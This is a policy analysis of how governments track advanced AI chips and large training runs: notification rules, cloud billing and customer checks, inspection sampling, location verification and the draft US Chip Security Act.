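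The order's revocation in January 2025 left the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) as only a proposed rule. Its comment period had closed on 11 October 2024. The rule relied on the Defense Production Act to compel answers. This 1950 statute lets the president demand reports and inspect records and premises, and BIS had already used it in January 2024 for a mandatory survey of AI developers. A later administration could try again without a new AI law, as long as Congress keeps the 1950 statute in force.

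### Training notices in Europe, California and New York

Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, or of learning that it will. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has had powers to enforce it since August 2026. Developers reserve computing power well ahead, so the Commission's guidelines expect them to estimate a large training run's total compute before it begins. A notice can therefore arrive before training starts.

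The notice must contain enough information to show that the model meets the threshold, but it does not have to list chips or data centres. Developers must also keep technical documentation that includes the amount of computing used and the training time, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. From these two figures an official can estimate how many chips the developer used. A run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 60 days needs an average of 3.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, or about 9,750 H100s at 40% utilisation. If the developer's cloud provider has a record of only 5,000, the developer must have used other chips, or one of the figures is wrong.

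The duty to notify applies to companies that put models on the European market. A developer that trains a model elsewhere and never offers it in Europe has nothing to notify, however large the training run. The notifications therefore give the Commission only a partial list of large training runs, and they don't show everyone capable of one.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original run. They must report mainly safety incidents, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The largest developers also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Developers do not have to report their total FLOP, their chips or the location of their clusters.

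New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, was amended to follow the same model and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Neither law makes the theft of a thousand chips a reportable event in itself. If a developer passed 10²⁶ operations without disclosing it, a state official would have to get the evidence from someone else, most likely the company that rented out the machines.

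### Energy reports from data centres

European energy law covers much smaller sites than any of these AI laws. Under the Energy Efficiency Directive, operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment report to a European database by 15 May each year. They give the site's location, owner, operator, floor area, installed power and energy use. A server with eight H100s needs 10.2 kilowatts, so 500 kilowatts is enough for 49 servers, or 392 chips. The revoked American threshold for clusters corresponded to about 100,000 H100s.

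Energy reports can help a regulator check an inventory it already has, but they cannot identify AI chips, because a hall of ordinary web servers can draw the same power. Suppose an owner declares 8,000 H100s at a site with no other computing equipment. The 1,000 servers, with eight chips each, should draw no more than 10.2 megawatts. If the energy report implies an average of 14 megawatts for computing, the other 3.8 megawatts could supply nearly 3,000 undeclared H100s. The owner may simply have forgotten to declare some storage machines, but an inspector can ask what is using the extra power.

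The Commission publishes only aggregate figures, so an AI regulator would need legal access to the reports for individual sites. Companies that filed those reports for energy policy might object to the new use. The database also leaves out sites used only for defence, which matter a great deal to an international agreement.

American energy surveys are less developed. In early 2024 the Energy Information Administration, the Department of Energy's statistical agency, used an emergency procedure to order cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use. A mining company and a trade group sued, and within weeks the agency dropped the survey and agreed to destroy the answers it had received. The dispute was about whether an emergency justified skipping the normal public comment period, so it does not show that such surveys are unlawful. In 2026 the agency began pilot surveys of data centres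 in Texas, Washington State and northern Virginia. A survey designed to forecast electricity demand will give an AI regulator totals and site sizes, but no serial numbers.

### Malaysia's export notices

Malaysia has one of the few notice rules written specifically for AI chips. Its trade ministry announced on 14 July 2025 that all exports, transhipments and transits of high-performance American AI chips would require a permit, according to The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025). The legal text is narrower. It requires 30 days' notice only from an exporter that knows or has reason to suspect that someone may use the chips in connection with weapons of mass destruction, according to the law firm Rahmat Lim's *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025). The ministry might still apply the directive more widely than this plain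 reading suggests.

The directive is also broader than the announcement in that it applies to advanced AI chips from any country. Its technical limits largely follow the American ones. For example, according to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia Introduces New Export Control Directive for Advanced AI Chips*, chips with a total processing performance below 4,800, about 30% of an H100's, are exempt if their makers did not design or market them for data centres.

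Once an exporter has given notice, the ministry decides whether the shipment needs a permit. The application must include a re-export licence from the country of origin and a classification from the manufacturer. Malaysian officials could therefore ask BIS whether an American licence is genuine and names the same buyer, which would be a better test than what the exporter says about itself. But they would see these documents only for exporters that had come forward. A smuggler who plans to sell chips to a Chinese internet company can say that the sale has nothing to do with weapons. Sixteen months after the directive, BIS still placed Malaysia among five countries with a higher-than-normal risk of diversion.

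The directive also does not cover a chip that stays in Malaysia while a company in China uses it over the internet. A regulator needs information from the cloud provider to learn about that use.

### What cloud providers can learn from billing

A cloud provider has to measure what each customer uses to charge for it. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that a regulator can already learn from this information how much computing a customer consumed and roughly what kind of job it was. The provider does not need to read the customer's code or data for either purpose.

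Suppose a bill shows that a customer rented 8,000 H100s for 60 days:

8,000 × 24 × 60 = 11.52 million chip-hours

At the H100's 16-bit speed and 40% utilisation, that comes to:

11.52 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 = 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is above the European threshold of 10²⁵ if the customer used all that time to train one model. The provider does not know the exact utilisation, but the total exceeds the threshold as long as utilisation was above 24%. California's threshold is 10²⁶, which the chips could not have reached. At 100% utilisation they would have performed 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 8.2 × 10²⁵ with 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast. The provider can therefore rule out, from the customer's bill alone, that this customer passed 10²⁶ operations on its machines.

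To tell training from other work, a provider can look at how the customer uses the chips. A large training run keeps thousands of them busy together for weeks, with heavy traffic between them. Chips that answer users' requests work in smaller groups, and their load rises and falls with the time of day. The distinction has become less clear because developers now train models partly by having them attempt huge numbers of problems, which looks like ordinary use. A customer could also disguise a training run by adding pauses or dummy traffic, though this would slow it somewhat. Heim and colleagues accept that classification is not yet robust to evasion.

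A compute provider cannot confirm what data went into a model, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. Secure hardware might eventually let customers prove these facts without revealing anything else.

Their proposal also covers companies that supply computing to themselves. Otherwise Meta, for example, could avoid reporting because its data centres have no outside customers to bill. Such a company still keeps usage logs, since its own teams compete for chips, but there are no invoices to check them against.

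### Checking who the customer is

Reported chip-hours are of little use to a regulator if the customer's name is false. In a know-your-customer check, the provider would establish the customer's legal name, address and means of payment when the account opens. For a large order, it would also find out who owns the company, where its ultimate parent has its headquarters and what the customer plans to do with the computing power. It would repeat the check if ownership changed or use rose sharply. Heim and colleagues compare the provider's role to that of banks, which have to identify customers, keep records and act against illicit payments.

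The United States has moved towards such checks in stages. Executive Order 14110 called for cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report those that trained highly capable models. BIS proposed a rule to require this in January 2024, but the order lapsed a year later. California's SB 1047 would have made operators of large clusters identify any customer, domestic or foreign, that rented enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

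BIS concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore rent the same chip in another country.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions through data centres in third countries. ("Super intelligence" is the American government's official term for AI under a recent executive order.) The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), requires a licence to supply advanced chips to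 a data centre if the supplier knows the site will provide significant computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 758 H100s at 15,824 units each. At 40% utilisation, that many H100s would take 39 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and more than a year to reach 10²⁵, the European limit. The threshold therefore applies to customers with far fewer chips than they would need to train a model at that limit in a practical time.

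If a data centre begins to serve such customers above the threshold after delivery, its owner or operator must get a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. Data centres that already did so have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027. Morrison Foerster says some of the rule's claims about whether earlier arrangements were legal are contestable. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the threshold.

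This is a licensing rule, not a general duty to report cloud use. BIS learns about a customer when a data centre applies for a licence, so it doesn't hear from a provider that wrongly decides it doesn't need one. To make that decision, chip exporters and data centres must investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. They may also have to investigate what customers use the chips for, because the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. If Heim and colleagues are right about the limits of billing data, a provider can see that a customer is training a large model but cannot tell whether it is a recommender system. The provider would have to take the customer's word or ask for more information.

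The same rule creates something close to a transfer notice. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, except where the recipient's ultimate parent is American. An American cloud company can therefore keep building in Malaysia without a licence for each shipment, but the company that exports or transfers the chips must report to BIS to use the exception.

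Licence applications provide similar information about direct sales to China, since each one identifies a buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips. Companies have more reason to apply when they have a chance of success.

Congress has considered a lighter approach for cloud providers. In June 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Department of Commerce, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Voluntary reporting may help an honest provider that worries about breaking confidentiality promises, but it will do little when the suspicious customer is the provider's largest.

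### Split accounts

A customer can try to stay below a threshold by dividing its work among several accounts. If the customer in the billing example split its work equally among three accounts in different names, each would show 3.84 million chip-hours, or about 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and none would reach the European threshold.

Splitting the work this way is hard to hide from a single provider, because the three groups of chips must constantly exchange data to train one model, and the provider runs the network between them. The provider could also count accounts that share a parent company or source of payment as one. Splitting the work among several providers is more effective, because each sees only part of it, but it is also slower, because links between data centres are slower than links inside one.

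The November 2026 rule adds up computing across data centres if their operators have linked them to share work as one system. Five unrelated data centres that each rent 700 H100s to the same Chinese customer would all be below the limit. A regulator could find such a customer by requiring providers to report customers well below the legal threshold and then combining the reports. If reporting began at a tenth of the threshold, a customer would need more than ten providers to reach the threshold without appearing in any report. This would also produce many more reports about customers who have done nothing wrong.

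### Self-reporting and duplicate reports

Almost every duty described here relies on companies to report on themselves. Heim and colleagues warn that developers have growing incentives to obscure their results. The usual remedy is a second report from a company with different interests. A cloud provider, for example, has no obvious reason to help a customer understate its chip-hours, and the provider's invoices have to match its own accounts and tax returns.

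The remedy works less well for the largest companies. Google designs its own chips, owns the data centres and trains its own models, so it would file the reports required of the designer, owner, provider and developer. The nearest independent figures come from the factories and memory suppliers, and these can show how many chips Google received but not what it did with them. Employees may be the only other source. The Future of Life Institute proposed a confidential channel for employees to report national security risks to BIS, partly in case their employer's account was misleading.

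When several companies report, the same chips may also be counted more than once. If a designer reports selling 10,000 chips, a cloud provider reports owning them and a developer reports using them, a careless official could record 30,000. Chips in transit can also appear in both the seller's and the buyer's stock on the same day. Serial numbers solve the first problem, and a rule about when ownership changes solves the second. Without serial numbers, a regulator should at least give each cluster an identifier and require every company that reports on the cluster to use it. The overlap then becomes useful, because the regulator can check whether the reports on a cluster agree, as they should.

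### Small firms and confidential customers

BIS expected its 2024 proposal to apply to between zero and 15 companies, all large, and estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. Divided among 15 companies, that is 333 hours each, or about eight weeks of work for one person. This expense is negligible for a company that can afford 100,000 H100s.

The estimate is of little use for judging a rule with a low threshold. A university with three servers may have nobody who handles export law, and a mistake in a form could put it in breach. Regulators can limit the burden by making the seller report the sale and asking small owners only to confirm their stock once a year and report transfers and losses. The November 2026 rule partly avoids the problem because a data centre with fewer than 758 H100s, and no links to others, cannot provide enough computing to need the new remote-access licence,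 whoever its customers are.

Customers have a stronger objection than small owners. Chip-hours reveal a developer's plans as readily as chip deliveries do, and its cloud provider may also be a competitor. The 2024 proposal would have protected the answers under the Defense Production Act, which forbids disclosure unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence. This protects reasonably well against publication, but it would not reassure a foreign company that does not want the American government to have the information at all. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that oversight could make American providers less attractive abroad, especially to foreign governments, and that AI work might move to countries with weaker rules. They therefore want other countries to adopt similar duties.

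Providers can reduce the intrusion by reporting only customers above a threshold, and giving only their identity, total chip-hours and likely type of work, not their code, data or prompts. Providers would report nothing about an ordinary business that rents a few dozen chips. If a developer rents ten thousand, the regulator would still learn the approximate size and timing of its training runs, because the rule exists to collect that information.

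## Checking that declared chips are where they should be

A seller, an owner and a cloud provider can all report the same chips even after the chips have left the building, so the regulator also needs some form of location verification. An inspector can visit, the owner can show the chips on camera or send some in, or the chips can respond to a signal over a network. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, said in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS had no reliable way of knowing where chips end up after the first export.

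### An on-site inspection

In the inspection procedure that Avellar and Grunewald propose for American export controls, the company being inspected first sends its export licence, a statement of what the chips are for, an inventory by serial number, a map of the racks, and its shipping and receiving logs. The inspectors then know which chip should be in which rack. The company also sends the names and credentials of the employees who will accompany the inspectors.

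Inspectors also need permission to enter. Avellar and Grunewald warn that tracking chips after a foreign company receives them may be impractical unless the two governments have agreed to cooperate, because it requires access to the company's records and possibly its premises. BIS has the most influence before the chips are exported, when it can make access a condition of the licence.

Inside the building, the inspectors pick a random sample from the inventory, find each chip and read its serial number. They compare the results with the owner's equipment database and BIS's files. At present these records are a poor basis for comparison, because general American record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. The exception is pre-approved foreign data centres, called Data Center Validated End Users, which must keep such logs and report to BIS twice a year. A registry would give inspectors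 a current list for every site.

Inspectors should also pick some chips from the racks and look them up in the registry, because checking a sample of registered chips can reveal missing chips but not chips that the owner never declared.

The inspectors take photographs of the equipment that record the time and place, and save copies of the matching inventory records. In their report, they list the serial numbers they checked, any discrepancies and the company's explanations, and recommend what should happen next. BIS can use the report to decide whether to visit again or renew the licence.

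### How many chips to check

Reading every serial number in a hall of 10,000 chips would take a long time. Checking a sample is enough if the regulator first decides the smallest number of missing chips it wants to be able to detect.

Let N be the number of declared chips, M the number missing and n the number that inspectors check. The chance that the first chip they look for is present is (N − M)/N. If it is, N − 1 chips remain on the list, so the chance for the second is (N − M − 1)/(N − 1). Multiplying n of these terms gives the chance that the inspectors find no gap at all:

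P(no gap found) = (N − M)/N × (N − M − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − M − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)

If the sample is a small part of the list, every term is close to 1 − p, where p = M/N is the share missing. The chance of finding at least one gap is then roughly:

P(at least one gap found) ≈ 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of 10,000 chips are missing and inspectors check 300 at random, the chance that they find at least one missing is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. More generally, if a fraction p of the chips is missing, inspectors have a 95% chance when they check n chips such that (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which makes n about 3/p.

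Small gaps are much harder to find. If only 10 of the 10,000 chips are missing, the shortcut gives an estimate of 3,000 checks. The exact formula gives about 2,600, because inspectors who have checked a quarter of the list have noticeably fewer chips left to check. To have a 95% chance of finding a single missing chip, they would have to check 9,500.

The number of checks needed depends little on the size of the site. To detect a 1% gap, inspectors need about 260 checks at a site with 1,000 chips and about 300 at a site with 100,000. Inspections are therefore much cheaper per chip at large sites.

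If 300 checks find nothing wrong, inspectors can be fairly confident that less than 1% of the chips are missing. But at this site, 1% is 100 chips, which is six times the size of the largest cluster that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored.

Inspectors must also spread the sample across many servers, because chips usually come eight to a server and a smuggler is likely to take whole servers. If 12 of the site's 1,250 servers are missing, checking every chip in 38 servers finds a gap only about 31% of the time. Checking one chip in each of 300 servers takes about the same number of readings and finds a gap about 96% of the time.

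### Why visits must be unpredictable

These probabilities hold only if the owner cannot influence what the inspectors see. An owner with two weeks' warning could borrow chips from another company or bring its own back for the inspection. An owner that knows which racks the inspectors will check needs to fill only those racks.

Predictable dates are nearly as bad as advance notice. If BIS visited every January, an owner could send its chips to a forbidden customer from February to December without any risk from inspections. If BIS picked the day at random, there would be a 92% chance that the visit fell while the chips were away. A second visit the following week also has to remain possible, so that the owner can't assume it is safe to move the chips after the first.

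Avellar and Grunewald would allow both scheduled and unannounced inspections, depending on the risk and the company's record. But their first step requires the company to upload its rack map before a visit, so the company would know an unannounced inspection was coming. A regulator could avoid this by requiring owners to keep those documents on file and update them with each quarterly statement of stock.

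### Inspectors can be deceived

In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro, an American server maker, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's summary of the indictment, the alleged scheme included fooling an inspection with non-working replicas, which carried manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, after the real servers had gone to China. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the visit. Whether or not the allegations are true, the method would work on any inspector who only counts machines and reads stickers.

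Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check the identity of everyone who meets them against the names submitted beforehand, examine labels for signs of tampering and test whether the equipment works. The strongest test is hardware attestation, which a replica cannot pass. The inspector picks a machine, sends its chips a new random number and checks that the signed reply includes that number and matches the registry.

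The inspector also has to make sure the reply comes from the machine in the rack. Staff could pass the request over the internet to the real chip in another country and send its answer back. Disconnecting the server from outside networks during the test would prevent this.

Checking many chips quickly can be worse than testing fewer carefully. If 1% of the chips are fakes and inspectors recognise only one fake in five, 300 checks have about a 45% chance of finding at least one, compared with 95% if inspectors recognised every fake they checked. They would need about 1,500 of the quick checks to reach 95%.

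### Checks by video

Inspecting by video saves the cost of travel. Avellar and Grunewald describe two versions. In the first, fixed cameras watch the equipment continuously, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's cameras do for nuclear material. UN inspectors in Iraq also used remote-controlled cameras at missile engine test stands. In the second, an employee carries a camera through the building while an auditor gives directions.

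AI can now generate convincing video in real time, so an auditor could be watching a data centre that does not exist. Auditors can guard against this by asking staff to do things they could not have prepared for, such as opening a particular server or holding up a code that the auditor has just read out. Each fixed camera should hold a cryptographic certificate of its identity and be in view of another camera, so that anyone who tampers with one appears on the other. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest laser scanners that detect movement around the equipment, because a cheat would then have to fake the video and the laser readings at the same time.

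These measures make cheating harder, but the auditor still sees only what the camera shows. A well-made replica looks the same on video as in person, and the auditor cannot pick it up or plug anything into it. Video is therefore most useful for confirming that little has changed since an earlier visit.

### Checks by post

An inspector can also ask the owner to send chips in. BIS would pick serial numbers at random from a registry and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to the nearest American embassy, consulate or commercial office. The deadline would leave little time to fetch chips from another country, and using an established courier would make it harder to send them from somewhere else. Staff would check the chips and return them. They would need secure storage and training in how to spot replicas and swapped labels, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places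 with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

They expect the returns to cause little disruption, because data centres already replace faulty chips and the returns would add only a small fraction to this routine work. At one American supercomputing centre with 1,056 export-controlled chips, staff replaced about 0.45% a year.

That is true only if BIS asks for very few chips. At the same rate, a site with 10,000 chips replaces 45 a year. If BIS's requests added a tenth to that number, it would ask for about five chips and have a 5% chance of finding a 1% gap. For a 95% chance, it would need to ask for about 300, almost seven times the usual number of replacements. Requests by post can still deter an owner who fears being caught by chance once in several years. They suit small owners, for whom a handful of chips is a meaningful share of the total, but they can't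 replace an inspection of a large site.

### Checks by documents and inventory software

The least intrusive check is to trace a sample of chips through invoices, bills of lading, customs filings and the receiving warehouse's records. Language models could do much of the reading. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method's effectiveness as low because companies can forge documents or hide behind complicated ownership structures. They think it is best used to confirm that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to forbidden customers.

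Many owners already use software to track their machines. Nvidia announced such a tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, it lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling. An honest owner might use it to support a declaration, but it is optional, so a smuggler could leave it off.

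### Timed network signals

A trusted "landmark" server at a known place can check a chip's location by timing how long the chip takes to reply. The chip signs its reply, so the server can tell which chip answered. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives a reply 10 milliseconds after sending its request, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of Singapore and cannot be in mainland China.

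*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the think tank that also published Avellar and Grunewald's report, made an early case for this method. The method locates a chip only to within a region. It is much less precise than satellite positioning, but it is harder to falsify and precise enough for export controls. Its precision depends on having a landmark server nearby. Traffic on real networks takes indirect routes, so a slow reply may come from a distant chip or from a nearby one on a poor connection.

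An owner can delay a reply on purpose, which makes the chip's location uncertain but doesn't make the chip look closer. Private high-speed lines can make a distant chip look closer than it would over the ordinary internet. Someone who gained control of a landmark server could falsify the measurements. These measurements also cannot locate chips that are switched off, in transit or absent from the registry, and they cannot show what a chip is computing.

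Other methods are needed to track chips in transit. American authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some high-risk shipments of AI chips, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Such devices suit an investigation of a particular shipment, but would be a poor way to monitor millions of chips.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that timed signals would cost less than $1 million for firmware development and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. Engineers have built a basic version for the H100. Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own version, which will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips.

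### CSET's comparison of methods

In October 2026 Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Tracking AI Chips*, with a companion piece on cost. Feldgoise explained the work to Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. The researchers compared five categories of method: physical inspections, postal inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning, estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, and timed signals.

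They judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed signals met all four. The others fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. The researchers recommend that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets all four criteria.

They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would find. Timed signals found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario.

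The scenarios' shared assumptions matter more than the number of scenarios, and a rough calculation shows which ones are important. If timed signals cost $12.5 million a year and cover a million exported chips, they would cost $12.50 per chip each year. If an inspection costs $20,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, inspecting a site with 100 chips costs $200 per chip, so signals are the obvious choice there.

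The result is less obvious at a site with 10,000 chips, 100 of them missing. Signals would cost $125,000 a year and, if they worked perfectly, would find all 100, at $1,250 per chip found. An inspector's sample of 300 would include about three of the missing chips, at roughly $6,700 per chip found. The inspector would then do a full count, however, and if all 100 chips were credited to the visit, inspection might have the lower cost per chip, depending on what the full count cost. The ranking at large sites therefore depends partly on what counts as a detection in the model.

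Timed signals have other drawbacks besides the cost of the servers. At the replacement rate in the American supercomputing centre, about 45 of the site's 10,000 chips would fail and stop responding each year. Someone would have to distinguish these from diverted chips, perhaps by visiting the site. Tee and Happel also warn that smugglers might be able to extract a chip's secret key and put it in a decoy, which would make the missing chip appear to be in place.

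Chip makers would probably run the landmark servers, while BIS would pay for its own inspectors, so any money Nvidia saved on servers would not increase BIS's travel budget.

CSET's finding is good evidence for using timed signals as the routine check, especially at the many small sites that inspectors would rarely reach, but weaker evidence against inspecting large or suspicious sites. Feldgoise himself says that signals have serious limitations and that inspections are a useful supplement, particularly for following up leads. He also says that location checks would deter some smuggling by making it more expensive, but that nobody can know how much.

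### Combining the methods

Avellar and Grunewald reach a similar conclusion without a cost simulation. They would use timed signals continuously, video occasionally to confirm the results, and on-site inspections for high-risk exports or when something looks wrong. This order makes sense because each step costs more than the one before and applies to fewer sites.

| Method | Meets CSET's four criteria | Avellar and Grunewald's rating of effectiveness | How an owner could cheat |
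|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Yes | High | Working access for inspectors only to genuine machines; replicas elsewhere |
| Chips sent by post | No | High | Replicas or swapped serial numbers |
| Video | No | Medium | Staged or AI-generated pictures |
| Inventory software | No | Not rated | Leaving machines out of the system |
| Timed signals | Yes | High | Manipulated delays or stolen keys |

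The clearest disagreement is about chips sent by post, where the two groups may be answering different questions. Avellar and Grunewald consider a method useful if it makes evasion more expensive, even if a determined smuggler can still get around it. CSET asks whether a method is secure enough for a company to rely on it alone. A check by post could be useful in Avellar and Grunewald's sense without being secure enough to meet CSET's standard.

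In a layered system where inspectors visit only after a signal raises an alarm, an owner who can fake a normal signal will never be inspected. The ratings don't reflect this weakness. The regulator should therefore keep some inspections for sites where every signal looks normal. If inspectors find chips missing there, the signals are unreliable.

### BIS's capacity and private auditors

BIS would struggle to carry out this many checks. Avellar and Grunewald describe its budget as small and its technology as outdated. The Trump administration requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, more than twice its earlier budget of $191 million, but Avellar and Grunewald expect that even this would not fully cover the shortfall. CSET's *Trump’s AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) points to staff shortages and delays in licensing. Transformer's *Chip location verification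 is the new export control battleground* says that BIS's lack of resources has made a crackdown on smuggling almost impossible.

Smaller companies and unknown owners hold about 3.36 million AI chips in the data that Koopmanschap and Barten used. If their sites averaged 1,000 chips, there would be 3,360 sites. If each team made 100 visits a year, which would keep it busy, BIS would need 34 teams to visit every site once within a year. Some of the sites are in the United States, where export checks would not apply, but many others probably hold fewer than 1,000 chips, which would increase the number of visits needed.

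Avellar and Grunewald therefore want BIS to accredit private auditors. An auditor could review documents, visit sites and run video checks, while BIS would investigate suspicious cases and impose penalties. No such accreditation system exists yet, and BIS would also have to give auditors access to confidential export filings, perhaps through a secure database. Exporters could do some of the checks themselves, voluntarily or as a condition of a licence.

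Private auditors would add capacity, but if the company under inspection chose and paid its auditor, the auditor would have a reason to overlook problems. BIS could instead assign auditors at random, collect the fees itself and repeat a small share of their inspections. Auditors would lose their accreditation if BIS later found gaps they had missed. BIS would still need its own inspectors, but far fewer than 34 teams.

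### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of location verification for exported AI chips. After a House committee passed it unanimously in March 2026, supporters tried to attach it to the annual defence bill. The negotiated text of that bill, which the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released on 8 December, includes language from the Act, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026). Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026) reported that the bill would require businesses to track their chips and that the House could vote on it that week. As of 9 December, the bill was not yet law.

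Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan had offered a full version of the Act in June, in the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Negotiators may have changed its terms since. Huizenga's version would require each exported data-centre AI chip to have a "chip security mechanism" that could reliably show whether someone had illegally diverted it to a country of concern. Despite the name, the mechanism need not be in the chip. The Secretary of Commerce could accept:

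- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination;
- periodic statements that all chips are accounted for, from an American company, its subsidiary or another firm that the Secretary considers reliable;
- timed signals to a trusted landmark server;
- any other method, or combination of methods, that can show with significant confidence that the chip has not gone to a country of concern.

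As first introduced, the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) defined the term only as a security mechanism in software, firmware or hardware, or a physical one. The longer list gives companies more certainty about what will count. It also gives large American cloud companies the easy option of relying on their own statements. To qualify, an American company or its subsidiary would have to certify that it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. That may be a reasonable concession to companies with much to lose, but it is still self-reporting, so a regulator should check a sample of the statements by another method.

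Each deadline in the June version runs from the day the Act becomes law. The dates in the table assume that the president signs it on 31 December 2026:

| Deadline | Date | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | 29 July 2027 | Report to Congress on the mechanisms that Commerce plans to propose |
| 270 days | 27 September 2027 | Proposed regulations |
| One year | 31 December 2027 | Final rule; exported chips must have a mechanism |
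| Two years | 31 December 2028 | First assessment of stronger mechanisms |
| Up to two years after that assessment | 31 December 2030 | Stronger mechanisms, if Commerce decides to require them |

The 2025 bill would have required the first mechanisms after 180 days, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Rehman, a blogger who writes as a non-lawyer, assumes that pressure from industry caused the delay. The deadlines are maximums, so Commerce could act sooner. The mechanisms apply when a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so a chip already running in Malaysia when the rule takes effect would seem to need one only if somebody moves or sells it.

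The duty to report diversion has become weaker. The text that the House committee passed in March, as Rehman quotes it, required the final rule to include a duty to tell BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, after reasonable time for repairs. In the June version, the final rule "may include" that duty. If the rule omits the duty, a company could receive no reply from a thousand chips and have no new obligation under the Act to tell anyone.

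The June version would also let Commerce record each exported chip's location and current user, and require companies to supply the information. This would be the legal basis for an export registry. Rehman wants the registry to be mandatory because its records would help enforcement now and could help verify a treaty later. Rehman also objects that the word "periodic" does not require random or short-notice inspections. Commerce could correct that in its regulations without new legislation.

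The June version makes several concessions to the industry. It does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, physical changes to hardware or checks on chips in the United States. The Secretary could waive its requirements after finding that they unduly burdened American competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national security, and that existing export-control powers had not done enough about the volume of foreign chips outside the requirements. Congress would get 30 days' notice of a waiver and a quantitative explanation.

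### Industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the Act in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to questions about his account. The working H100 prototype is better evidence that timed signals are possible than either side's statements, but it does not prove they would work reliably across millions of chips, many of them behind restrictive corporate networks.

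Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible on that scale, and that a location means little without context. A chip in Singapore might be serving an American company's customers or belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. This is a good argument against relying on location alone, but the Act's main purpose is to find chips that have physically gone to forbidden countries, and for that location is what matters. Finding out who uses a chip in Singapore requires the customer checks that cloud providers can make.

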